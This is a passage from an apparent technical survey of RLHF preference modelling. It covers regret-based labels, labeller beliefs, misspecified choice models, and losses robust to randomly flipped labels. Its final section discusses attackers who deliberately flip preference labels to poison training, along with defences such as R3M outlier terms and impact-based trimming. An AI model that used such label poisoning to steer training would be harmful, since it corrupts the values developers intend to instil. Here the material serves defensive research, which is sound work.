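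They also proved that unlimited regret-based labels always identify a reward with the right optimal policies, while unlimited labels based on partial return may not. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a gamble either wins w or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is worth taking only if w exceeds 10. Someone who judges by partial return and never errs prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, whether w is 9 or 11, so we can't tell from the labels whether to gamble. Occasional errors would help, because we could estimate w from their frequency.

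A second problem is that adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change comparisons of equally long clips, so these comparisons cannot be used to identify the constant, even when people make errors. The constant can still change which behavior earns the most reward. For example, a van that would otherwise earn the most by reaching its destination quickly can earn more by never arriving.

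The two formulas give the same result when comparing ordinary chatbot replies. A complete reply's regret is the best attainable reward minus the reply's own reward, and the best attainable reward cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) point out that most RLHF for language models is single-step in this way, and they expect the choice of formula to matter for longer tasks.

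*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but training assumes they judge by partial return. Negated regret is also a sum over steps, so the fitted model estimates how far each action falls short of the best one. Using this estimate as a reward would do no harm if the fit were perfect, since optimal behaviour would earn a total of zero and anything else would earn less. However, the fit does not determine the constant added to every step's value. If good actions come out slightly above zero, the agent again gains by never finishing.

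### Mistaken beliefs about what the model can do

The regret formula scores each action as if perfect actions will follow, but the model in training may be far from perfect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a flawless driver but worse for a clumsy one, so the right label depends on how well the car will drive after training.

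Their altered formula replaces perfect play with the play that the labeller expects:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(α · (A_belief(clip 1) − A_belief(clip 2))).

A_belief measures how much better or worse each action in the clip is than what the labeller expects of the agent, assuming the agent then behaves as expected. It sums these differences and may give later steps less weight.

Dandekar and colleagues bound the loss from a labeller's wrong belief under strict conditions: the labeller compares single actions, the labels contain no noise, and the policy can learn each situation separately. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where the discount factor γ is the weight on each step relative to the step before. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100δ.

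They then simulated labellers and agents in a small grid with cliffs. Each agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, and each labeller assumed a value for that share, which could be right or wrong. The table gives the agent's average score after training.

| Share of random moves the labeller assumed | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
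| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs about the agent gave the best score in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which did twice as well when the labeller wrongly thought it flawless. The same mistake lowered the score by only 0.4 points at 30% random moves and 1.1 points at 50%, whereas underrating a flawless agent lowered it by at least 4.4. These results give stronger support to the claim that the labeller's beliefs matter than to the claim that assuming perfect play is a bad default.

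Dandekar and colleagues also ran a study with people. Participants first watched a simulated car drive well, watched it drift across lanes and crash, or saw no video. They then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. The analysis included 138 of the 259 participants, and only their most confident answers. Those who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving slightly more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). Neither group differed clearly from the participants who saw no video.

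Participants who saw the crashes also wrote less favourable comments about the car's skills, which suggests that the video changed their beliefs. The video may also have made them warier of fast driving in general, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

### People who are still learning

A person can also be wrong about their own tastes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries films of many genres before discovering a love of thrillers. An observer sees only the choices and wants to infer the reward behind them. The data are actions and not comparisons, but the choice rule has the same form:

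P(choosing a at time t) is proportional to e^(α · R_t(a)),

where R_t is the person's current estimate of the reward. The true reward stays fixed, unlike in preference drift, and R_t approaches it over time.

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method for this kind of learner, the observer counts how often the person has chosen each option, takes the logarithm of each share and divides by α. They prove that the average error shrinks towards zero as choices accumulate, provided the observer knows α and the person keeps choosing every option now and then.

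Early mistakes affect the estimate less as later choices outnumber them. Suppose the true gap between two options is 1 and α is 1, but for the first 100 choices the person believes the gap is −1. The method estimates the gap at 0.78 after 1,000 choices and at 0.98 after 10,000.

The result is much weaker for a "no-regret" learner, someone whose average shortfall from the best single choice goes to zero. Such a person may end up choosing only thrillers, whether they dislike every other genre or like all genres equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can recover the whole reward in this case. However, an observer who copies the person's last choice does nearly as well as the person, so the favourite can still be learned.

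All of this work is theoretical and uses no data from people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that their noisily rational learner isn't a realistic model of bounded rationality, since it ends up with a perfect estimate of the reward.

### How much damage a wrong choice model does

No model of human choice will be exact, so it matters in practice how quickly the learned reward degrades as the model becomes less accurate. Two studies of people's actions, rather than their comparisons, seem to have opposite results on this question.

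In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and an illusion of control, and tried to infer their rewards from their behaviour. When the inference method modelled the bias correctly, most biases, at some strength, made behaviour more informative about the rewards than perfectly rational behaviour was.

In their driving example, a short-sighted driver reveals more about their reward function than a far-sighted one. The driver has one of four possible reward functions and is approaching slower traffic. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, while one who plans three steps ahead swerves past on the right, but only if speed matters a great deal to them. Guessing among the four reward functions gives a loss of 1.39. Watching the far-sighted driver reduces the loss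 only to 1.38, while watching the short-sighted driver reduces it to 0.69.

The occasional errors in Knox and colleagues' gamble are useful for the same reason. If someone picks the better response 73% of the time, we can infer how much better it is, whereas we could infer only the ranking if they always picked it.

This benefit depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as merely noisy, with α = 10, the inferred reward could be worse than the starting guess. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't see the large one further off. Under the noisy model, this choice implies that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. The high α probably adds to the harm, because it means mistakes are assumed to be rare. Modelling the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was usually still much better than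 assuming noise.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines smaller errors in the choice model, measured by the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones. Its first theorem shows that when actions lie on a continuous scale, even an arbitrarily small divergence can lead the method to infer a badly wrong reward.

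The proof changes the person's choice probabilities for the actions that appear in the data and almost no others. Real people have no reason to behave like this. The construction is also hard to apply to preference labels, which have only two possible values.

The second theorem is more reassuring. It assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence, so better models of people give a smaller bound on the error.

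The error in the inferred reward shrank as the assumed model came closer to the real behaviour, both in simulations with biased players and in a moon-landing game with a model of ten people's play. The players in the landing game had trouble allowing for gravity, a bias the researchers had not chosen in advance. The only unknown in that game was the position of the landing pad, which is much easier to infer than what makes an essay good.

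Hong and colleagues' guarantee gives little information about the size of errors. They also bound the divergence that results from misjudging a person's discount factor η, the weight the person gives to later consequences. With five possible moves and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound allows a divergence of up to 50 when η is assumed to be 0.9 but is really 0.8. But the divergence between a person who always makes the same move and a model that moves at random is only 1.6.

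The two studies are compatible. Chan and colleagues tested large errors in the choice model, such as ignoring short-sightedness completely, while Hong and colleagues showed that small errors in the model usually cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But a small error can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, setting α to 1 makes the predicted choice probabilities differ from the real ones by an average divergence of only 0.07, and the fit still ranks C above A. The effect depends on whether the error in the choice model is correlated with a difference between responses, which can't be determined from the size of the error alone.

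### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no method, however flexible, could learn both the reward and the biases from a person's behaviour, even if it knew exactly what that person would do in every situation.

They describe a person by a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward whatsoever, some planner connects the two, so the behaviour rules out no reward at all. Three of the possible explanations are especially simple:

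- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do and succeeds at every step.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do and fails at every step.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that the usual preference for simpler theories does not rule out such explanations. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation contains enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The three explanations above add only a line or two to that description, so they are among the shortest.

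A sensible explanation must also specify a real reward and the strength of each bias, so it is probably longer. This last step is a conjecture, supported by the complexity of known biases and by people's disagreements about what is rational. Part of the argument holds without this conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation in which the person wants the opposite of everything and always errs, and this explanation is about as simple as the original.

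In the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator chooses one response over another with probability σ(αΔ), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. Reversing the signs of α and every reward leaves this probability unchanged, so labels alone cannot show whether annotators choose what they like or consistently choose what they dislike. Researchers usually rule out the second reading by assuming that α is positive.

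Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They conclude that learning needs some of them, but they are not pessimistic, because people routinely judge what others want and where they err, and often agree. The main question is then how strong the assumptions must be. Hardly anyone would dispute the weak assumption that α is positive, but the strong assumption that it is the same for every question is probably false.

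Evidence other than the choices themselves can support assumptions about how people's rewards lead to their choices. Knox and colleagues taught people the reward and then watched how they chose, so they could directly observe the planner, the process that turns rewards into choices. A team could measure annotators' biases in this way on questions with known answers and correct for them on other questions. However, the biases may not carry over, because the questions that most need human judgement have no known answers.

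The kidney study recommended asking people for their reasons, which are another source of evidence. An observer with no assumptions would have to treat those reasons as more behaviour to explain. In practice, it seems safer to assume that people can partly explain themselves than to assume that their errors are pure noise.

The argument therefore rules out learning preferences without assumptions, which RLHF has never tried to do, but it also undermines the hope that more data will eventually show which choice model is right. Even when data reveal that a model is wrong, for example because the gaps between A and B and between B and C do not add up to the gap between A and C, they cannot show whether the error is in the reward or the planner.

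### Training people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people choose as the formula assumes, instead of changing the formula. They tested this in the delivery game, again after teaching participants the true reward.

Displaying each clip's partial return or regret moved people's choices towards the displayed quantity. This works only when the reward is already known, so it mainly shows that people's choices can be influenced. Training people to work out one of the two quantities themselves also moved their choices towards it, with ten participants in each group. Rewording the question, the easiest method, had clear effects only for some formulas in some settings.

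Training also has to carry over to tasks where nobody knows the reward. In a follow-up, participants learned a formula in the delivery game and then judged clips from a visually different game with its own rewards. Partial-return training carried over, but regret training did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret calculation tired participants, and those trained in it reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method.

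Closer agreement with the formula did not always produce a better reward. When people were trained in regret, the rewards learned from their labels with the regret formula more often led to near-optimal behaviour. People trained in partial return also followed their formula more closely, but the rewards learned from their labels did comparatively poorly. A team that trains its annotators therefore has to choose a formula that people can follow and whose labels contain enough information about the reward.

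Such training is meant to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. In these experiments the researchers had supplied the reward, so they could compare the results with it. Ordinary annotation has no such standard, and a team's instructions could change the annotators' values without the team noticing. Dandekar and colleagues raise a similar worry about showing labellers videos of the agent. They recommend showing a representative sample of its current behaviour, because a selection that hides its failures would bias the labels.

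## Learning a reward from wrong or flipped labels

Someone who chooses exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes can still click the wrong button, which records the opposite of the label they intended. The flip rate ε is the probability that this happens.

### What random flips do to the reward gap

In the simplest case, ε is the same for every pair and every annotator. Suppose an annotator intends to choose response A over response B with probability p. The label records A if they intended A and no flip occurred, or if they intended B and a flip did. The probability q of a recorded A is therefore

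q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

With a true reward gap of 2, p is 0.88. A flip rate of 20% lowers q to 0.73, and fitting without correcting for the flips gives a gap of about 1. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps at the same flip rate.

| True gap | Intended choices of A | Recorded choices of A | Gap in an uncorrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
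| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

Because flipped labels keep q below 80%, the learned reward gap can't exceed 1.39, however large the true gap is. Small gaps shrink to about 60% of their true size, and large ones shrink much more. Changing the KL coefficient β can't fully undo this uneven shrinkage, though it can correct the error that arises when the rationality parameter α is too low by the same factor everywhere.

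Uneven shrinkage can change a ranking. Suppose A beats B by 4, C beats D by 2, and D beats B by 1.5, so A is better than C by 0.5. If annotators compare only these three pairs, the fit puts A above B by 1.32 but C above B by 1.79 (0.99 + 0.80), and so ranks C first.

### Label smoothing and the unbiased loss

Write L(A, B) for the ordinary loss on a label that records A over B, which is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). A common remedy is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023. It mixes in a little of the loss for the opposite label:

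smoothed loss = (1 − ε) · L(A, B) + ε · L(B, A).

Smoothing prevents overconfidence. With a single label, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, while the smoothed loss with ε = 0.2 is lowest at a gap of 1.39. But smoothing adds to the shrinkage that flips cause. With plenty of labels, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of (1 − 2ε)q + ε, where q is the share of labels that favor A. This is the flip formula applied a second time. With ε = 0.2, flips reduce a true gap of 2 to about 1, and smoothing reduces it further to 0.56.

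Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, looked for a loss that equals the clean loss on average. Try a weighted sum a · L(A, B) + b · L(B, A) for a label that records A over B. If the annotator intended A, the label records A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, so the average is

[(1 − ε)a + εb] · L(A, B) + [(1 − ε)b + εa] · L(B, A).

For this to equal L(A, B), the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. The second condition gives b = −εa / (1 − ε). Putting that into the first gives a = (1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε), and hence b = −ε / (1 − 2ε). The result is the loss that Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO:

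unbiased loss = [(1 − ε) · L(A, B) − ε · L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε).

The unbiased loss differs from smoothing in its minus sign and its division. If a model already has the correct gap of 2, its clean loss on an intended A is 0.13. With ε = 0.2, the unbiased loss is −0.54 when the label is right and 2.79 when it is flipped. Averaging these with weights of 80% and 20% gives 0.13 again.

The price is a larger spread. L(B, A) − L(A, B) equals the model's gap Δ, so the two possible values of the unbiased loss differ by Δ / (1 − 2ε), and its variance is

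ε(1 − ε)Δ² / (1 − 2ε)².

At a gap of 2, the variance is 1.8 with 20% of labels flipped, 5.3 with 30%, 24 with 40% and 99 with 45%. Without the division by 1 − 2ε, the variance stays bounded and the same policy minimises the loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues note. But the average difference between a good policy and a bad one also shrinks, so the learner needs as many labels as before.

For a policy with d parameters trained on n labels, their upper bound on the error is of the order of √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε). Keeping the bound the same as it would be with no flipped labels takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, the same multiple as for the close comparisons discussed earlier. The proof assumes good coverage and a log-linear policy, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for each prompt.

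A third option is to put the flip formula straight into the likelihood:

corrected likelihood loss = −log[(1 − 2ε) · σ(r(A) − r(B)) + ε].

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that this loss has its minimum in the right place when the assumed flip rate is correct, because the model can fit q only by getting p right. Chowdhury and colleagues' objection that this loss is also biased, since its average does not equal the clean loss, therefore matters less than it seems.

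The losses differ in how strongly one label pushes the reward gap towards itself. The next table gives the push with ε = 0.2.

| Loss | Model contradicts the label by 2 | Model is undecided | Model agrees with the label by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Smoothed | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Unbiased | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Corrected likelihood | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The unbiased loss has the largest gradient at every reward gap, even on labels that the model strongly contradicts. It relies on other labels for similar pairs to cancel the updates from wrong labels. Where there are none, the loss falls without limit as the reward gap grows, so a flexible model can become more overconfident than with ordinary DPO. The corrected likelihood gives less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts, which helps if the model is right but slows learning if it is wrong.

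### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

All three losses need a value for ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that it is known, and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the true flip rate is 20%. With unlimited labels, the unbiased loss and the corrected likelihood both arrive at these gaps:

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 |
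| 10% | 1.30 |
| 20% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 3.10 |
| 30% | grows without limit |

Assuming too low a rate leaves part of the shrinkage in place, but assuming too high a rate is more dangerous because no finite gap can then produce the recorded 73% majority under the assumed noise. A team that is unsure of the rate should err on the low side.

Labels for one pair of responses aren't enough to determine the flip rate, since a 73% majority fits a reward gap of 2 with 20% flips as well as a gap of 1 with none. Pairs in which one response is clearly much worse are more informative. If agreement never rises above 80% even on these, the flip rate is probably near 20%. Questions with known answers also give an estimate, provided that labelers make mistakes on them as often as on the rest.

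In their own tests on film-review sentiment and assistant dialogues, Chowdhury and colleagues found that robust DPO did better than both ordinary DPO and smoothing under added noise. A later comparison was less favourable to the unbiased loss at high noise. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward models on randomly flipped labels and averaged their accuracy over several test sets. With 20% of labels flipped, the unbiased loss scored 70.0%, smoothing 69.9% and the ordinary loss 67.8%. With 40% flipped, the ordinary loss scored 63.4%, the unbiased loss 62.3% and smoothing 61.9%. The growth in variance would explain why the unbiased loss fell behind the ordinary loss.

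### When plain training tolerates random flips

Correction may be unnecessary if only the order of two responses matters. A flip rate below 50% never moves q to the other side of 50%, so with enough labels for each comparison, the majority still gives the right order. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study when this also holds for new pairs. They analyse DPO and two related methods after a limited number of training steps, because teams usually stop fine-tuning before the loss reaches its minimum.

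In their setting, prompts fall into two clusters in the space of the model's internal features. One of two possible answers is right throughout the first cluster, and the other is right throughout the second. If the clusters are far enough apart, the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly stays below a small bound, and the bound doesn't depend on ε as long as

ε ≤ 1/2 − constant · ((2 + c) / c) · √(log N / N).

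Here N is the number of labels and c measures how tightly each cluster is packed. The square root falls from 0.083 with 1,000 labels to 0.011 with 100,000. The factor in front is 2 for a tight cluster with c = 2, and 21 for a loose one with c = 0.1. A large dataset of clear-cut pairs can therefore tolerate almost any random flip rate below 50%, while loosely clustered data need far more labels to tolerate the same rate. At a flip rate of exactly 50%, the expected error is also 50%.

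This fits the experiment by Gao and colleagues described earlier, in which performance declined gently up to 30% noise and steeply above 40%. Im and Li also checked the assumption about clusters, using Llama-3.1-8B's features for statements about an AI's personality. The average cosine similarity between a statement and the centre of its cluster was 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Those are simple tasks, and features for comparisons of long essays may be much less tightly clustered.

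Under the theorem, a pair is correct whenever the reward gap has the right sign, so a model can get every pair right with gaps half their true size. But the policy also depends on the size of the gap. With β = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4, while a gap of 1 multiplies them by only 2.7. Plain training is therefore a reasonable choice when flips are random, labels are plentiful and the team tunes β afterwards. The guarantee doesn't cover flips that favour a particular kind of response.

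### Annotators who differ in reliability

Some annotators mislabel more often than others, and a dataset that records who gave each label can be used to estimate each annotator's error rate. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden values and refitting the model. Each annotator k has a flip rate ε_k and thus a reliability of 1 − ε_k. RE-PO repeats four steps.

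1. Compute p, the probability that the current policy gives to the recorded preference.
2. Compute the confidence w that the label is right: w = p(1 − ε_k) / [p(1 − ε_k) + (1 − p)ε_k].
3. Train the policy on w times the loss for the recorded label plus 1 − w times the loss for the reversed label.
4. Set the annotator's reliability to the average confidence in their labels. In practice, each batch moves it only a tenth of the way.

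For an annotator with a reliability of 90%, the confidence in a label is 99% if the policy agrees with it by a gap of 2, 90% if the policy is undecided, and 55% if the policy contradicts it by a gap of 2. If the annotator's reliability is 60%, the confidence in the same contradicted label is 17%.

The net push on the reward gap in step 3 is w − p. Substituting the formula for w shows that this equals the push of the corrected likelihood, so with a reliability of 80%, RE-PO produces the last row of the earlier table. RE-PO adds an estimate of the flip rate.

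RE-PO gives less weight to suspicious labels from generally reliable annotators, and reverses labels only from annotators whose reliability has fallen below 50%. Whenever reliability is above 50%, w is larger than p, so a low-confidence label still pushes the gap in its own direction, though weakly. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' claim that low confidence turns training towards the true preference.

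Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the policy's probabilities are already correct. They acknowledge that this assumption is idealised, and that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. When they added known amounts of noise to labels and trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the estimated reliability closely followed the true one.

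In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without adding any label flips. They measured the win rate, adjusted for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge. The first dataset didn't identify annotators, so the method used one reliability for all labels. The second, MultiPref, had labels from 227 people.

| Training data | Model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
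|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| UltraFeedback prompts | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The seven-point gain in the first row depends on the starting reliability, which was set to 0.9. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was between 30.9% and 31.4%, less than three points better than DPO. The MultiPref gains are more relevant because those labels came from people and the method could distinguish between annotators.

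### Flips that depend on the pair

Long or confusing responses probably cause more mistakes than short ones. Xu and colleagues therefore give each pair its own flip rate in a method called flipping-aware DPO. It uses the corrected likelihood with ε replaced by

ε(pair) = σ(weighted sum of the pair's features).

The features are the average and absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities, and of the rewards implied by the policy. Because the differences are absolute, swapping the two responses doesn't change the flip rate. Training begins with a warm-up for the flip model, then alternates between updating that model and updating the policy.

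If the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds 50%, the label counts as evidence for the rejected response. At exactly 50%, the label has no effect. A single flip rate below 50%, shared by all pairs, cannot produce either result.

Xu and colleagues prove that the policy is correct if the flip model is correct, and that the flip model converges to the correct answer if the policy is correct. Neither result covers training that starts with both wrong, which seems to be why the warm-up matters. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with a warm-up and 77–85% without.

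The next table gives their main results, measured as accuracy on clean test pairs.

| Model and data | DPO, 20% flips | Flipping-aware, 20% | DPO, 40% flips | Flipping-aware, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 59% | 70% | 52% | 71% |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 84% | 98% | 59% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 74% | 79% | 65% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 71% | 78% | 62% | 78% |

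No other method tested, including smoothing and robust DPO, exceeded 67% at a flip rate of 40%. At the same flip rate, flipping-aware training also improved responses more than DPO did, with Llama-3.1-8B beating its starting model in 68.5% of comparisons, versus 56.1% after DPO.

Such large gains are possible because the flips were systematic. Xu and colleagues scored every pair with a logistic formula on features of the same kind, and flipped each pair that scored above 0.8. At an overall rate of 40%, nearly all pairs of some kinds were flipped and hardly any of others. Ordinary training learns the reverse of the true preference for the affected kinds. The flip model can detect these kinds because preferences learned from the unaffected pairs predict their labels wrongly. The average flip rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm that flips do.

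Real mistakes may not follow such a formula, and the benefit seems smaller without added flips. Pythia-1B's accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 68% to 73%, but its win rate stayed at 67%.

The symmetric features also leave out an important kind of error. Annotators who are too easily impressed by length, for example, will make mistakes mainly when the shorter response is better. The flip model's input includes how much the lengths differ but not whether the better response is the longer one, so the model can't represent this bias.

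### Dropping, reversing and neutralising pairs

Some methods handle suspicious examples directly, without modeling the probability that a label was flipped. Pan and colleagues propose SelectiveRM, which compares each label with the scores of similar responses. It applies to labels that rate a single response as good or bad, not to labels that compare two responses.

The method matches labelled examples to the reward model's predictions. Each match has a penalty, which is low when the two responses have similar meanings and the label fits the predicted score. The algorithm minimises the total penalty but has to match only part of the data, for example 80% if the estimated noise is 20%. Labels that conflict with the scores of similar responses have high penalties, so they tend to be left unmatched and drop out of training.

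With 20% of labels flipped, SelectiveRM lowered the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method came close, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. On HelpSteer, a version that could leave examples out but ignored similarity of meaning reached 0.065, so leaving examples out accounts for most of the gain. Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it scored 0.745 for safety with SelectiveRM and 0.727 with ordinary reward training.

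A single model that filters its own data may reinforce its own mistakes. If it has wrongly learned to favour long answers, it will discard the labels that would correct it. Zhang and colleagues' collaborative reward modelling therefore trains two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels it assigns the highest probability, and the other model trains on that selection. Each model keeps a share of pairs equal to one minus the estimated noise rate. Training moves from easy pairs to hard ones so that the two models progress at a similar pace.

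| Random flips | Ordinary reward model | Collaborative reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 63.4% | 68.2% |

These averages come from the same comparison as the robust DPO figures above. The gains were largest for models trained on HH-RLHF and tested on RewardBench, which is outside the training distribution. They were 11.1 points without added flips, 10.4 with 20% of labels flipped and 9.9 with 40%. The improvement without added flips might come from errors already in the data or from the easy-to-hard ordering. Although two models make different random mistakes, they can still share a bias that runs through all the labels, and then neither corrects the other.

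Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, argue that dropping a flipped pair wastes information, because its reverse would be a good label. For each pair, their method blends three losses, which keep the label, reverse it, or neutralise the pair by pulling its reward gap towards zero. The blend depends on z, the policy's current gap for the pair minus the recent average gap, divided by the recent standard deviation. A high z favours keeping the label, a low z favours reversing it, and a z near zero favours neutralising the pair. The method stays close to ordinary DPO early in training and whenever it is unclear which treatment is right.

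Because the method measures each gap against the average, it can lean towards reversing a label that the policy agrees with. If the average gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, for example, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has z = −1.5 and leans towards reversal. The method's diagnostics are consistent with frequent reversal. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of labels, the reversal option received 27% of the total weight, and when they flipped 30%, it received 47%. They warn that the weights guide training and are not estimates of how many labels are wrong.

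PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The next best method, rDPO, won 55.5%. Cho and colleagues cite a different paper for rDPO from the one by Chowdhury and colleagues. When Cho and colleagues flipped between 5% and 30% of the labels for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, PLC-DPO still won 62–71% of comparisons with DPO trained on clean labels. The test set for this experiment has only 80 questions, so each of these figures could easily be off by ten points.

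When Cho and colleagues removed one treatment at a time, reversal mattered most. The average win rate on four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without reversal, and to 57.6% without neutralising. Neutralising should matter more when many pairs are true ties. After they replaced 30% of pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO, while RE-PO won 51.6%.

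RE-PO also did poorly in the 57 combinations, averaging 49.2%, no better than ordinary DPO. This conflicts with the gains that Cao and colleagues reported. However, Cho and colleagues used one fixed recipe, a different judge and, for most tests, different base models, and RE-PO is sensitive to its settings. A team that adopts it will probably need to tune it, and may see no gain otherwise.

### Deliberately corrupted labels

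An attacker who can change labels will choose the ones that do the most damage, so a model of average error rates offers little protection. A defender can instead assume that few labels are corrupted. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) proposes R3M, a method that gives each pair i an outlier term δ_i. The probability of the recorded label becomes σ(Δ_i + δ_i), where Δ_i is the reward gap in favour of that label. Training fits the reward and the outlier terms together, with a penalty of λ|δ_i| added to the loss for each pair. This penalty keeps most outlier terms at zero if most labels fit the reward well.

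Setting the derivative with respect to δ_i to zero gives the best δ_i for a given reward. If the reward model already gives the label a probability of at least 1 − λ, δ_i is zero. Otherwise, δ_i raises the probability to exactly 1 − λ. The gradient from each label with respect to the reward gap has magnitude one minus the label's probability, including δ_i, so it never exceeds λ. For example, if the model scores the rejected response 2 points above the preferred one and λ = 0.3, the magnitude is 0.3, compared with 0.88 without δ_i.

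This cap limits each label but not many labels pushing the same way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider a defender who knows only that an attacker flipped at most K of N labels. For log-linear policies, flipping a label changes its contribution to the training gradient by a fixed amount:

impact = β × the distance between the two responses' features.

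The defender can compute the impact before training, even from corrupted data, because it doesn't depend on the policy's current parameters or on which response the label prefers. The trimming defence removes the K pairs with the highest impact, without trying to identify which labels the attacker changed. A softer version keeps these pairs at a lower weight.

Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and the attacker can flip 100. The 100 highest impacts are 1 and all others are 0.2. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 0.010 (100 × 1 / 10,000). After the 100 highest-impact pairs are trimmed, the remaining flips can shift it by at most 0.002 (100 × 0.2 / 9,900). But most of the removed pairs were genuine, and losing them also shifts the gradient. Yang and colleagues' bound on this second shift is 0.012 here, so the total bound is 0.014.

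The guaranteed total is then worse than the worst attack without any defence. This holds in general, because the formula for the second shift includes the undefended worst case as a term. Trimming helps when the actual harm is far below the bound, which happens if the removed pairs would have affected the policy in much the same way as the remaining ones. They may not, since pairs of very different responses may be the most informative in the dataset.

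Experimental results on three preference datasets match this analysis. Removing pairs outright helped most when the attack concentrated on high-impact pairs, while the softer version gave a more gradual trade-off between protection and lost data. Yang and colleagues developed the theory for policies with fixed features, and their tests on other policies used only small models.

### Wrong labels, minority views and hard cases

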